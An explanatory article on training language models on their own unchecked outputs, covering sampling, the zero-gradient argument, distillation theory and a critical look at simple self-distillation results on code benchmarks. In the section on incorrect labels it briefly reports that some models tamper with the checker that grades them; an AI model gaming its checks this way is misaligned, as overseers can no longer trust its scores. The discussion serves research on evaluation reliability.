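# Self-training on incorrect model outputs: distribution reshaping or correct labels?

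## What is self-training, and what counts as an incorrect output?

Self-training means training a language model on outputs that it or an earlier copy of it produced. Researchers usually check the outputs first and throw away the wrong ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) skipped this check in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. In one experiment, a model became better at programming after training on samples, most of which contained no code.

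This result should not happen if models learn from good examples and get worse from bad ones, as is usually assumed. Researchers have offered several explanations for it and for related results in mathematics, and they disagree about whether correct answers play any part. To tell these explanations apart, readers need some background on how models produce text, how training changes them, and what people mean when they call an output incorrect.

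### Sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating until the output ends. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

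Small risks of error compound over a long output. Suppose a program has 200 positions where only one token is correct, and one wrong token makes the program fail. If the chance of a wrong token is 1% at each position, about 13% of samples contain no wrong tokens. At 0.1%, about 82% contain none. So a model can get much better at writing programs without learning any new way to solve the problems.

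Temperature, written T, is one of two settings that control the draw. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it, so two candidates at 90% and 10% become 75% and 25% at T = 2, and roughly 99% and 1% at T = 0.5.

The other setting is truncation, which means sampling only from the most likely tokens. Sampling from the full distribution tends to produce bad text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together have too much probability. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most likely. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, so it keeps fewer tokens when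 the distribution is more concentrated.

### Training and scoring

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of each example, averaged over the examples. Training lowers this loss by giving more probability to the tokens that appear in the examples. The formula has no term for whether an example is correct. When a model is fine-tuned on its own outputs, any outside information about correctness must therefore come from the choice of examples.

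Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward uses correctness in a different way. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the common procedure in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such rewards. The model produces a group of responses to one prompt, and a program compares each with a reference answer or runs it against unit tests, then gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Each response's score, called the advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight pass, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes responses with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. When all eight get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

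Papers usually report code results as pass@1 and pass@5, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual estimator: draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ on pass@5. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97%, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A rise in pass@1 alone may therefore mean only that the model has become more consistent.

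### The filtered recipe

The belief that models learn from their own outputs because those outputs are correct owes a lot to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples in the prompt. For each training question, the model wrote a rationale (a short chain of reasoning) and then an answer. The researchers discarded every rationale whose answer did not match the reference, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the resulting model to write the next round's rationales. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and removed the hint before training.

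On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this raised GPT-J's accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when it was trained to answer directly and 36.6% when it was only prompted to reason.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled the idea up with Google's PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, kept up to ten correct ones per problem, fine-tuned the base model on those, and repeated. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose by about 6 percentage points. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered performance.

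Their training objective is the ordinary fine-tuning objective with each sample's term multiplied by its reward, which makes it r(x, y) log p(y | x). The reward acts as the filter because r is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for an incorrect one. Setting r to 1 everywhere gives unfiltered self-training, which is what Zhang and colleagues did.

Zelikman and colleagues' filter relies on their stated assumption that rationales reaching correct answers are of better quality. They had some evidence that bad reasoning hurts training. When they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 to collect more data, more rationales reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, the written working in arithmetic turned into nonsense, and the trained models performed worse. This seems to conflict with the programming result, although the models and tasks differ.

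In their most careful comparison, Singh and colleagues trained one model on human-written solutions to about 5,000 mathematics questions and another on correct model-written solutions to the same questions. The model trained on model-written solutions did better. Since both sets of solutions were correct, something other than correctness made the difference. They guessed that a model's own solutions are closer to what it already tends to write.

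### Four meanings of "incorrect"

Claims that models learn from incorrect data run together four different things, and evidence about one does not carry over to the rest.

An output can be degenerate, meaning it breaks down into fragments, repetition or a jumble of languages and is unusable as an answer. Sampling at high temperature without truncation produces many such outputs.

A coherent solution with a wrong final answer is a much milder case, because the method may be sound apart from one multiplication error. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built whole training sets from such solutions. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, sorted them by final answer and kept one with a wrong answer. Much of their training data came from models stronger than the ones they trained, so their results apply only indirectly to self-training.

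Some outputs reach the right answer through invalid steps, and the filtered recipe keeps them. One STaR question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and then correctly answered "tree". The question has five options, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Lucky guesses are rarer in mathematics, but invalid steps can still lead to right answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several kinds, including a sign error that doesn't matter because the question asks for an absolute value, and "miracle steps", where the correct expression appears after confused working without being derived.

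Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how common this can be. They trained small models only on valid reasoning for synthetic school-mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid chains had correct syntax and arithmetic but used quantities the problem did not call for.

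Finally, the error can lie in the label or reward attached to an output, even when the output itself is good. Gupta and Joshi trace such errors to wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the answer from the text, weak checkers or tests, and models that tamper with the checker. Checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct responses. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests more often let incorrect programs pass. Some researchers deliberately assign rewards at random to study the effects. Rewards that are random, wrong or unrelated to correctness are called spurious rewards.

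These categories are hard to keep separate. In a study by Zhu that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers built a set of wrong labels from a model's own wrong answers, but 16.4% of the labels turned out to be right. Anyone who reports training on "100% incorrect" data should say who checked that the data was incorrect.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to distribution reshaping, a change in how probability is spread over outputs that uses no information about which outputs are correct. In the example of the 200 positions, training would only need to move probability out of the tail. If this explanation is right, the gain should depend on the temperature and truncation used to draw the samples, and it should shrink only slightly when correct samples are replaced with wrong ones drawn at the same settings.

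Reshaping does not guarantee a gain, though. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked answers for five rounds. The entropy of those answers, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by 60%, while accuracy on a separate test went from 57.3% to 56.7%. The test was multiple choice and scored from the probabilities of the option letters, so there was no long output that a stray token could ruin. Anyone who attributes a gain to reshaping must still explain why it helps on that task.

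A more conservative explanation is that wrong samples contain correct material. A solution with a wrong last line may have nine correct lines above it. Chandra and colleagues propose this as one reason for the gains they found. If they are right, the benefit should shrink as more of the steps are corrupted, and unreadable text should give no benefit. Gains from a mostly unusable training set do not refute this explanation, because the usable remainder may be producing them. Training without that remainder would test this. The other reason they propose is that the samples are close to the model's own distribution, which they test by having a model reword human solutions, changing the style and keeping the content.

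Training may also make a model use a habit or format it already has, such as reasoning at greater length. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, against 29.1 with true rewards. Meanwhile, the share of its answers with reasoning written as code rose from 65% to over 90%. If a habit causes the gain, it should become more frequent as accuracy rises, and models without a suitable habit should gain little. Llama and OLMo models often did gain little, but model family alone does not reliably predict the gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo-2 went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% under random rewards. Its training prompts had random tokens in place of questions and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

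It is also possible that the model already contained information about correctness before self-training. Sharpening moves probability towards outputs the model already favours, so a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time will become right nearly always. If the figures are reversed, it will become wrong nearly always. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this information "hidden knowledge", meaning that the model's certainty tracks the quality of its answers and training makes the better answers easier to obtain.

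*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning methods that reward confidence or agreement with the majority answer. These methods worked where the model's initial confidence matched correctness and failed badly where it did not, and with continued training the gains rose and then fell. If the model's preferences act as hidden labels, self-training should therefore help on problems where its favourite answer was already right, do damage on the others, and raise pass@1 more than pass@5. Sharpening those preferences also reshapes the distribution, so the two accounts overlap. They differ on problems the model usually gets wrong, where clearing junk tokens out of the tail could still help but strengthening a wrong favourite could not.

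Or the gain may be partly an artefact of measurement. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that the original training data of Qwen2.5 models included popular mathematics benchmarks, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training on spurious rewards causes such a model to retrieve stored answers. That kind of gain should disappear on newly generated problems. Grading can also distort the results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting the final answer can by itself change scores on MATH by up to 10 points, so a model that has only learned to put its answer where the grader can extract it will seem to have learned mathematics. Finally, if researchers try many temperatures and checkpoints for the trained model, then compare its best score with the original model's score at default settings, they will find some improvement even if training did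 nothing useful. That part of the gain should disappear if they search the original model's settings equally thoroughly.

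## How can a model change by training on its own unchecked outputs?

In theory, unfiltered self-training should have no effect. If a model trains on samples from exactly its own distribution, the first update is zero on average, whether the samples are right, wrong or unreadable. Zhang et al. and Sumit et al. both base their explanations on this result. If it holds, any systematic change has to come from how people draw, select or train on the samples.

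### Why exact samples give no direction

Write s for the prompt plus the tokens so far, and p(v | s) for the probability that the next token is v. Training on token v moves the model's weights in the direction that increases log p(v | s). That direction is the gradient, written ∇ log p(v | s). The model drew the token itself, so v turns up with probability p(v | s), and the average direction over all possible draws is

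Σ p(v | s) × ∇ log p(v | s)

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so this equals

Σ p(v | s) × ∇p(v | s) / p(v | s)

The two probabilities cancel:

Σ ∇p(v | s)

A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum:

∇ Σ p(v | s)

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

∇ 1 = 0

The same steps work for whole outputs in place of single tokens.

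Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. It computes these from raw scores called logits, one per token. Training on a token raises its logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. Training on a draw of A therefore raises A's logit by 0.10, while training on a draw of B or C lowers it by 0.90. In 100 typical draws, the 90 increases total 9 and the 10 decreases total 9, so they cancel. The changes to B's and C's logits also cancel. This happens whichever token is correct, so if B were the only right answer, the model would still not learn that.

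The result holds only on average. A batch of 100 draws might contain 94 As, and the model will then move slightly towards A. Optimisers also rescale gradients, so a zero average gradient does not guarantee a zero average step. Once the weights have changed, the stored samples are no longer draws from the current model, so the argument does not cover a second pass over them. Sumit and colleagues interpret the result as predicting no systematic drift, which still allows random change.

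### What breaks the balance

Changing the sampling rule changes the distribution the model is trained to match. The table shows several rules applied to the same three tokens. The last column gives the entropy in nats (natural-log units).

| Sampling rule | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.23 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
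| T = 2 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| T = 2, then top-k with k = 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.51 |

With top-p at 0.95, the sampler keeps tokens A and B, because A alone falls short of the threshold and the two together reach 0.96. It drops C and divides the other two probabilities by 0.96. The average push on each logit is the new target minus the current probability: +0.0375 for A, +0.0025 for B and −0.04 for C. Since C never appears in the training data, training keeps pushing its logit down. Zhang and colleagues point out that this push weakens as C's probability shrinks but never ends, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero.

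A model that fitted the T = 2 samples perfectly would behave at ordinary temperature as the old model did at T = 2. A second round at the same setting would flatten its distribution further, to about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. Raising the temperature makes both B and C more likely, which helps only if both are reasonable continuations. Adding truncation removes C and leaves B at more than three times its original probability. Zhang and colleagues' method usually combines temperature and truncation.

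Training repeatedly on the same samples can sharpen a model even when those samples were drawn exactly from its own distribution. If 100 prompts each have these same three probabilities and the model draws one sample for each, about 90 prompts get A, six get B and four get C. A model trained on these samples until it memorises them will put nearly all its probability on one token for each prompt. The probabilities averaged over the prompts are still about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, but little uncertainty remains for any single prompt.

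Selecting samples also shifts the target. If a checker rejects every A, the remaining samples are 60% B and 40% C, and training moves the model towards those proportions. Filtering without checking correctness, such as by keeping only the samples the model was most confident about, will also change the model.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that once cross-entropy training has converged, a model's average entropy on its training data equals its average loss on that data. They found that this held closely in two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. If a model cannot reproduce its target exactly, its entropy ends up higher than the target's by the size of the mismatch. This result also doesn't depend on whether the text is correct. It fits the point about repetition, since training on the same samples again lowers the loss on them,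 and at convergence the entropy on them must be equally low.

### Five rounds of sharpening

Sumit and colleagues tested these ideas by changing one part of a self-training loop at a time. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode switched off. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all its answers for two epochs (full passes over the data). They repeated this process for five rounds in total, each time using the newly trained model to answer the same questions. After each round, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice exam questions that were not in the training pool.

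In the standard loop, the entropy of the model's own answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats between the first and last sets of training answers. Each round kept an average of 79.5% of the entropy. The table shows how this percentage varied across versions of the loop. The model's accuracy before any self-training was 57.3%.

| Version of the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Final accuracy |
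|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 0.795 | 56.7% |
| Exact sampling, two passes | 1 | 0.856 | 57.2% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 0.944 | 56.9% |
| One pass and exact sampling | 1 | 1.003 | 58.2% |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 3 | 0.881 | 56.4% |
| More confident half of the answers, two passes | 1 | 0.830 | 56.2% |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 3 | 1.313 | 56.9% |

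With one pass over exact samples, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.296 nats. This is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, though the result comes from a single run. The researchers attribute most of the sharpening in the standard loop to repetition and the rest to truncation.

As the model became sharper over successive rounds, truncation got stronger and left less variety in the samples. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of positions, so top-p sampling always picked it there. After five rounds, this was true at 90% of positions.

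The evidence about repetition is a little less clear. A single pass also halves the number of training steps, so the researchers ran a control that trained twice on a random half of the answers. The control kept 0.881 of the entropy per round, less than the single pass did, so fewer steps cannot fully explain why the single pass sharpened less. But the control also sharpened much less than the standard loop. That could be because it made half as many updates or because it repeated half as many answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

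Selecting outputs by confidence gave worse results than selecting them at random, as one would expect if the model is mostly refitting answers it was already sure of. This comparison used one seed and one selection rule.

None of this improved accuracy much. Final accuracy was between 55.2% and 58.2% in all 19 versions of the loop that the researchers ran, including several with modified loss functions. With 600 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about two percentage points, so these differences are mostly noise.

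If self-training mostly changes the temperature, accuracy could stay flat here. The test counts an answer as correct if the right option has the highest probability, and changing the temperature never changes which option is highest. A long program sampled token by token could still benefit, as in the earlier example of 200 positions.

Sumit and colleagues have evidence that the change was mostly in the model's temperature. They first calibrated the original model so that its confidence matched its accuracy. After each round of training, they rescaled the new model's probabilities so that its average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original. This needed no new labels and corrected the overconfidence almost as well as refitting the temperature to the right answers. The remaining calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.090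 without new labels and 0.089 with them. The method also worked on an 8-billion-parameter model.

A change of temperature doesn't explain all the damage. Among the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Even the version with flat entropy became underconfident on the multiple-choice test, so keeping the spread of one kind of output constant evidently doesn't keep everything else constant.

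So a model's distribution can change a lot without the model becoming more accurate. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether correct labels matter. Accuracy was still only 56.9% when the researchers replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, but the model was learning short answers to trivia questions, and the exam questions may not have tested what it learned.

### Bad teachers and smoother targets

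The idea that wrong outputs can be useful for training is older than these experiments and comes partly from knowledge distillation, in which a student network trains to match a teacher network's output probabilities. People generally assumed that the teacher helped because its probabilities contained information the student lacked, such as which classes of image resemble each other.

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, tested this with very bad teachers. They trained a ResNet18 network for a single epoch on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and it reached only 15.48% accuracy. A smaller network, MobileNetV2, scored 68.38% without a teacher, 70.65% with this one, and 71.05% with a fully trained ResNet18. So a teacher that was wrong about five images in six gave most of the benefit of a good one.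 The gains were smaller on a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, where one network improved by only 0.15 points with a teacher that was 9.41% accurate.

Their explanation is that the teacher works like label smoothing. An ordinary training target gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Label smoothing mixes this target q with a uniform distribution u:

q′ = (1 − α)q + αu

With 100 classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.901 and every other class 0.001, so training pushes the network less strongly toward extreme confidence. Distillation at temperature 1 uses the same formula, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the uniform distribution u. A bad teacher's probabilities act as rough, uneven smoothing, and even a teacher that gives every class equal probability, and so has chance accuracy, can help.

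But the formula still contains q, the true label, so the student trained on the correct label for every image, and the bad teacher only softened it. Unfiltered self-training has no true-label term, so the result does not show that a model can learn from wrong outputs alone.

In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), a student network learns to match the outputs of an untrained teacher with random weights. A simple linear classifier was more accurate when fitted to the student's internal features than when fitted to the teacher's features or the raw pixels. Since the teacher had no correct information to pass on, the improvement must have come from the training process itself. However, the student's initial weights were close to the teacher's, and the classifier needed true labels, so the result is evidence that this training can produce useful features, but not that it can produce correct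 answers.

Later work on language models supports part of Yuan and colleagues' account. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with 24 different teachers. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.3% relative to ordinary pretraining, although the student became slightly worse at predicting text. The two weakest teachers made the student worse on every measure. Training on the teacher's distribution alone was generally worse than mixing it with real text, and the weaker teachers worked best at the smallest weight tried, 0.2. Lu and Liu picked the best of six weights separately for each kind of evaluation, so some of the smaller gains may come from this selection.

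Sumit, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Label Smoothing in Disguise?*, found a more limited benefit in Bangla text generation. Distillation did not beat ordinary fine-tuning on reference outputs when training stopped at the right time. When training ran for ten epochs, students fine-tuned the ordinary way lost 0.030 to 0.044 on a word-overlap score between 0 and 1, while distilled students lost only 0.005 to 0.025. Label smoothing without a teacher closed most of that gap. In one comparison, a teacher that scored 0.29 lower produced students that scored at most 0.009 lower. Here the teacher helped mostly by protecting against overfitting.

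### Self-distillation as regularisation

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) worked out what happens when a model repeatedly retrains on its own predictions. They studied regression, where a model fits a curve to noisy points, with a penalty for complexity. This penalty is a form of regularisation, a term for anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

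One can split the training targets into patterns, from smooth to jagged. Each round of fitting multiplies a pattern by

d / (d + c)

where d is larger for patterns that the penalty favours, usually the smooth ones, and c reflects the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, a pattern with d = 10 keeps 91% of its size in one round and a pattern with d = 1 keeps 50%. After three rounds they keep 75% and 12.5%. (In the full theory c changes between rounds, but the less favoured patterns still shrink faster.) Since noise tends to be jagged, the first few rounds can remove more noise than signal. Further rounds remove signal as well, and eventually the model predicts zero everywhere.

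Mobahi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in image classifiers when they ran more than ten rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their theory also includes a version of the zero-gradient result. If the model fits its targets exactly, its predictions give the next round the same targets, so every later round returns the same model.

The theory does not apply directly to language models that train on sampled text. In the regression setting, the model trains on its own full numerical predictions, which the penalty has already smoothed. In the standard loop of Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, the model trained on one sampled answer per question and became sharper.

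Whether extra regularisation helps depends on how strongly the first model was already regularised. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) analyses this for linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, using a student trained on a mixture of true labels and the first model's predictions. With the best mixing weight, the student beats the first model at almost every penalty strength. If the original penalty was too strong, however, the best weight on the predictions is negative, which pushes the student away from them. Training on the predictions alone helps only when the original penalty was weak, and can otherwise make the model worse.

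In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), the same three authors studied the case where the original labels are no longer available. The student sees only new inputs and the first model's predictions for them. It can still outperform the first model, or do much worse. Combining the two models' predictions with the right weight almost always offers an improvement. They show that a small set of labelled examples is enough to find that weight, but the first model's outputs and the unlabelled inputs alone are not.

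## What happened when a code model was trained on mostly unusable samples?

In trivia experiments by Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, training a model on unchecked answers changed how it spread its probability but left its accuracy about the same. Zhang and colleagues at Apple trained models on unchecked programs instead, and their best model gained 12.9 percentage points on a programming benchmark. They call the method simple self-distillation (SSD).

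### The recipe

The prompts were about 10,000 problem statements from rStar-Coder, a public collection of competitive programming tasks. The original model wrote one solution for each problem. Nobody ran the programs or compared them with reference solutions. A filter removed only obvious failures, such as empty responses and one-line stubs.

The main model was Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1.6, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8. They then fine-tuned it on these samples with the standard cross-entropy loss, and chose new decoding settings for testing the fine-tuned model.

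Training ran for 2,500 steps with 32 examples per step. That is about eight passes over the data, or more if several samples were packed into one example. This repetition may have sharpened the model's output distribution, on top of the effects of temperature and truncation. The "thinking" models in the study, which write out long reasoning before they answer, trained for only 300 steps, or roughly one pass.

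### Results on programming problems

LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of competitive programming problems, grouped by when they appeared. Version 6 has 131 problems from February to May 2025. With ten samples per problem, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, equivalent to solving about 17 more problems.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure on five other models: a smaller Qwen3 instruct model, two Qwen3 thinking models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All six models, including the original, improved by between 2.1 and 12.9 points. The smallest gain amounts to fewer than three problems and could easily be noise.

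Pass@5 often rose by more than pass@1. The model card for Apple's *SSD-Qwen3-4B-Instruct*, one of the trained models, gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | pass@1 | 34.0% | 41.5% | +7.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | pass@5 | 41.0% | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | pass@1 | 34.3% | 45.7% | +11.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | pass@5 | 45.4% | 61.9% | +16.5 |

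If training had only made the model more consistent, pass@1 should have risen more than pass@5. But the researchers tested the original model at a temperature of 0.7 and the trained one at 1.1, and a higher temperature can raise pass@5 without any training by making the five attempts differ more. The original model's attempts were probably quite similar, since its pass@5 on v6 was only seven points higher than its pass@1.

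### Losses outside programming

The training prompts were all programming problems, so Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on other tasks. The table shows scores, before and after training, on four of these tests: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), the shell-script part of HumanEval, the part of CruxEval that asks for a program's output, and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Model | AIME 2024 | Shell scripts | Program output | MMLU |
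|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 5.9 → 10.1 | 68.4 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 78.7 → 78.4 |

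The 30-billion-parameter models' scores barely changed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost almost 16 points on shell scripts and 6 on AIME, which is a lot to lose for a gain of 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6.

Llama's AIME score fell almost to zero. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it often wrote a block of code where the test required a number. So, at least in this model, training on unchecked programs strengthened a tendency to answer with code, whatever the question.

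Format may also explain some of the gains. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 39.5% on predicting program output, about half the score of the instruct model of the same size. That gap seems too large to come only from a weaker understanding of code. The thinking model more likely lost points for how it presented its answers or for hitting the length limit, and training probably fixed part of that.

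### The stress test at temperature 2.0

Qwen3-30B-Instruct could already solve many programming problems, so many of its unchecked samples were probably correct. To test whether the gain depended on good programs, Zhang and colleagues made the samples much worse by raising the sampling temperature to 2.0, switching off truncation and keeping every output without applying their light filter.

About 62% of the outputs had no extractable code. About 37% had some reasoning followed by a code block, but even outputs that looked coherent at first often stopped making sense partway through. In one example, twelve lines of sensible Python are followed by a jumble of languages on line 13.

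The final training loss was 11.29. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of about 11.9. So the average training token was nearly as hard to predict as a random one. Outputs that break down tend not to end on their own, so gibberish probably made up an even larger share of the tokens than of the samples.

The trained model still improved, with pass@1 rising from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. The pass@1 gain of 5.7 points is less than half the 12.9-point gain from the standard recipe. Some of that difference may be due to worse programs and some to the missing truncation, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

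The gains by difficulty were:

| Problems | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +6.8 | +5.1 |
| Medium | +2.2 | +9.9 |
| Hard | +7.3 | +13.8 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the improvements concentrate on hard problems. This is true of pass@5, but on pass@1 easy problems gained almost as much as hard ones, and medium problems gained little. With 131 problems split across three difficulty levels, chance may explain some of this unevenness, including the small lead of the hard problems.

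The researchers conclude that correct programs may not be the main source of the gain. The experiment supports this, but the training set still contained some correct material. Some of the 37% may have been working programs, and many broken samples began with good code. Training only on the text after each sample broke down would have been a much cleaner test.

### How much of the gain comes from the measurement?

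The 48.1% is the best of 100 scores. Zhang and colleagues saved ten checkpoints during the stress test and tested each at ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. They selected the best score on the same 131 problems they used to report the gain, while the original model's 42.4% came from one standard setting.

With ten samples on each of 131 problems, random sampling gives each score a standard error of at most 1.4 points. If all 100 settings were equally good, the highest score would be up to 3.5 points too high on average. That is much of the 5.7 points, but not all. The settings around the best one also scored within a point or two of it, so the best score was not an isolated lucky result.

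Of the 100 settings, 62 beat the original model, whereas around half would have done so by chance if training had made no difference. The way scores varied with temperature is better evidence. They held up between 0.6 and 1.1, dropped below the original model's at 1.3, and fell further at 1.5. So training probably did improve the model within a limited range of temperatures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. To estimate it more reliably, the researchers could have chosen the checkpoint and temperature on the 374 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, then reported the score on v6.

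The headline result has a milder version of this problem, since the team also used v6 to search over sampling temperatures for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Apple lists the same decoding settings for both versions of the benchmark, and the pass@1 gain was larger on v5. Even if the team tuned those settings on v6, overfitting to v6's problems can't explain the larger gain on v5.

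The original and trained models also use different decoding settings. Each entry below lists the temperature, top-k and top-p, in that order. A top-p of 1.0 excludes no tokens.

| Model | Original model, tested at | Training samples drawn at | Trained model, tested at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.9, none, 0.8 | 0.8, 20, 0.8 | 0.7, 20, 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.7, 20, 0.8 | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 1.1, 20, 0.8 |
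| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.6, 20, 0.95 | 1.1, 20, 0.95 | 0.7, 20, 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.7, 20, 0.8 | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 0.9, 20, 0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.6, 20, 0.95 | 1.2, 20, 0.95 | 0.7, 20, 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0, none, 1.0 | 1.2, none, 1.0 | 1.0, 20, 0.95 |

The problem is clearest with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers tested the original model without truncation and the trained model with both kinds of truncation. Truncation can reduce stray errors without any training, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from SSD. Finding out would require testing the original model with the same truncation.

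Llama has a similar problem, because its trained version used a lower temperature and an extra top-k limit. It is also the only model whose training samples were generated at a temperature below 1, so not every gain can depend on flattening the distribution during sampling.

For the Qwen models, the main difference is the test temperature. Zhang and colleagues also searched over decoding settings for the original model, and they report that even its best setting did not close the gap. This is the most important control in the study because it rules out the possibility that the gap came from testing the original model at a bad temperature.

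### What other groups found

Apple has released the 4-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one, so anyone can rerun the tests on them. Rerunning them would confirm the scores but not show whether the training recipe works again from scratch. Other groups have mostly trained on unchecked samples as a baseline for their own methods. They used different settings, and their results are mixed.

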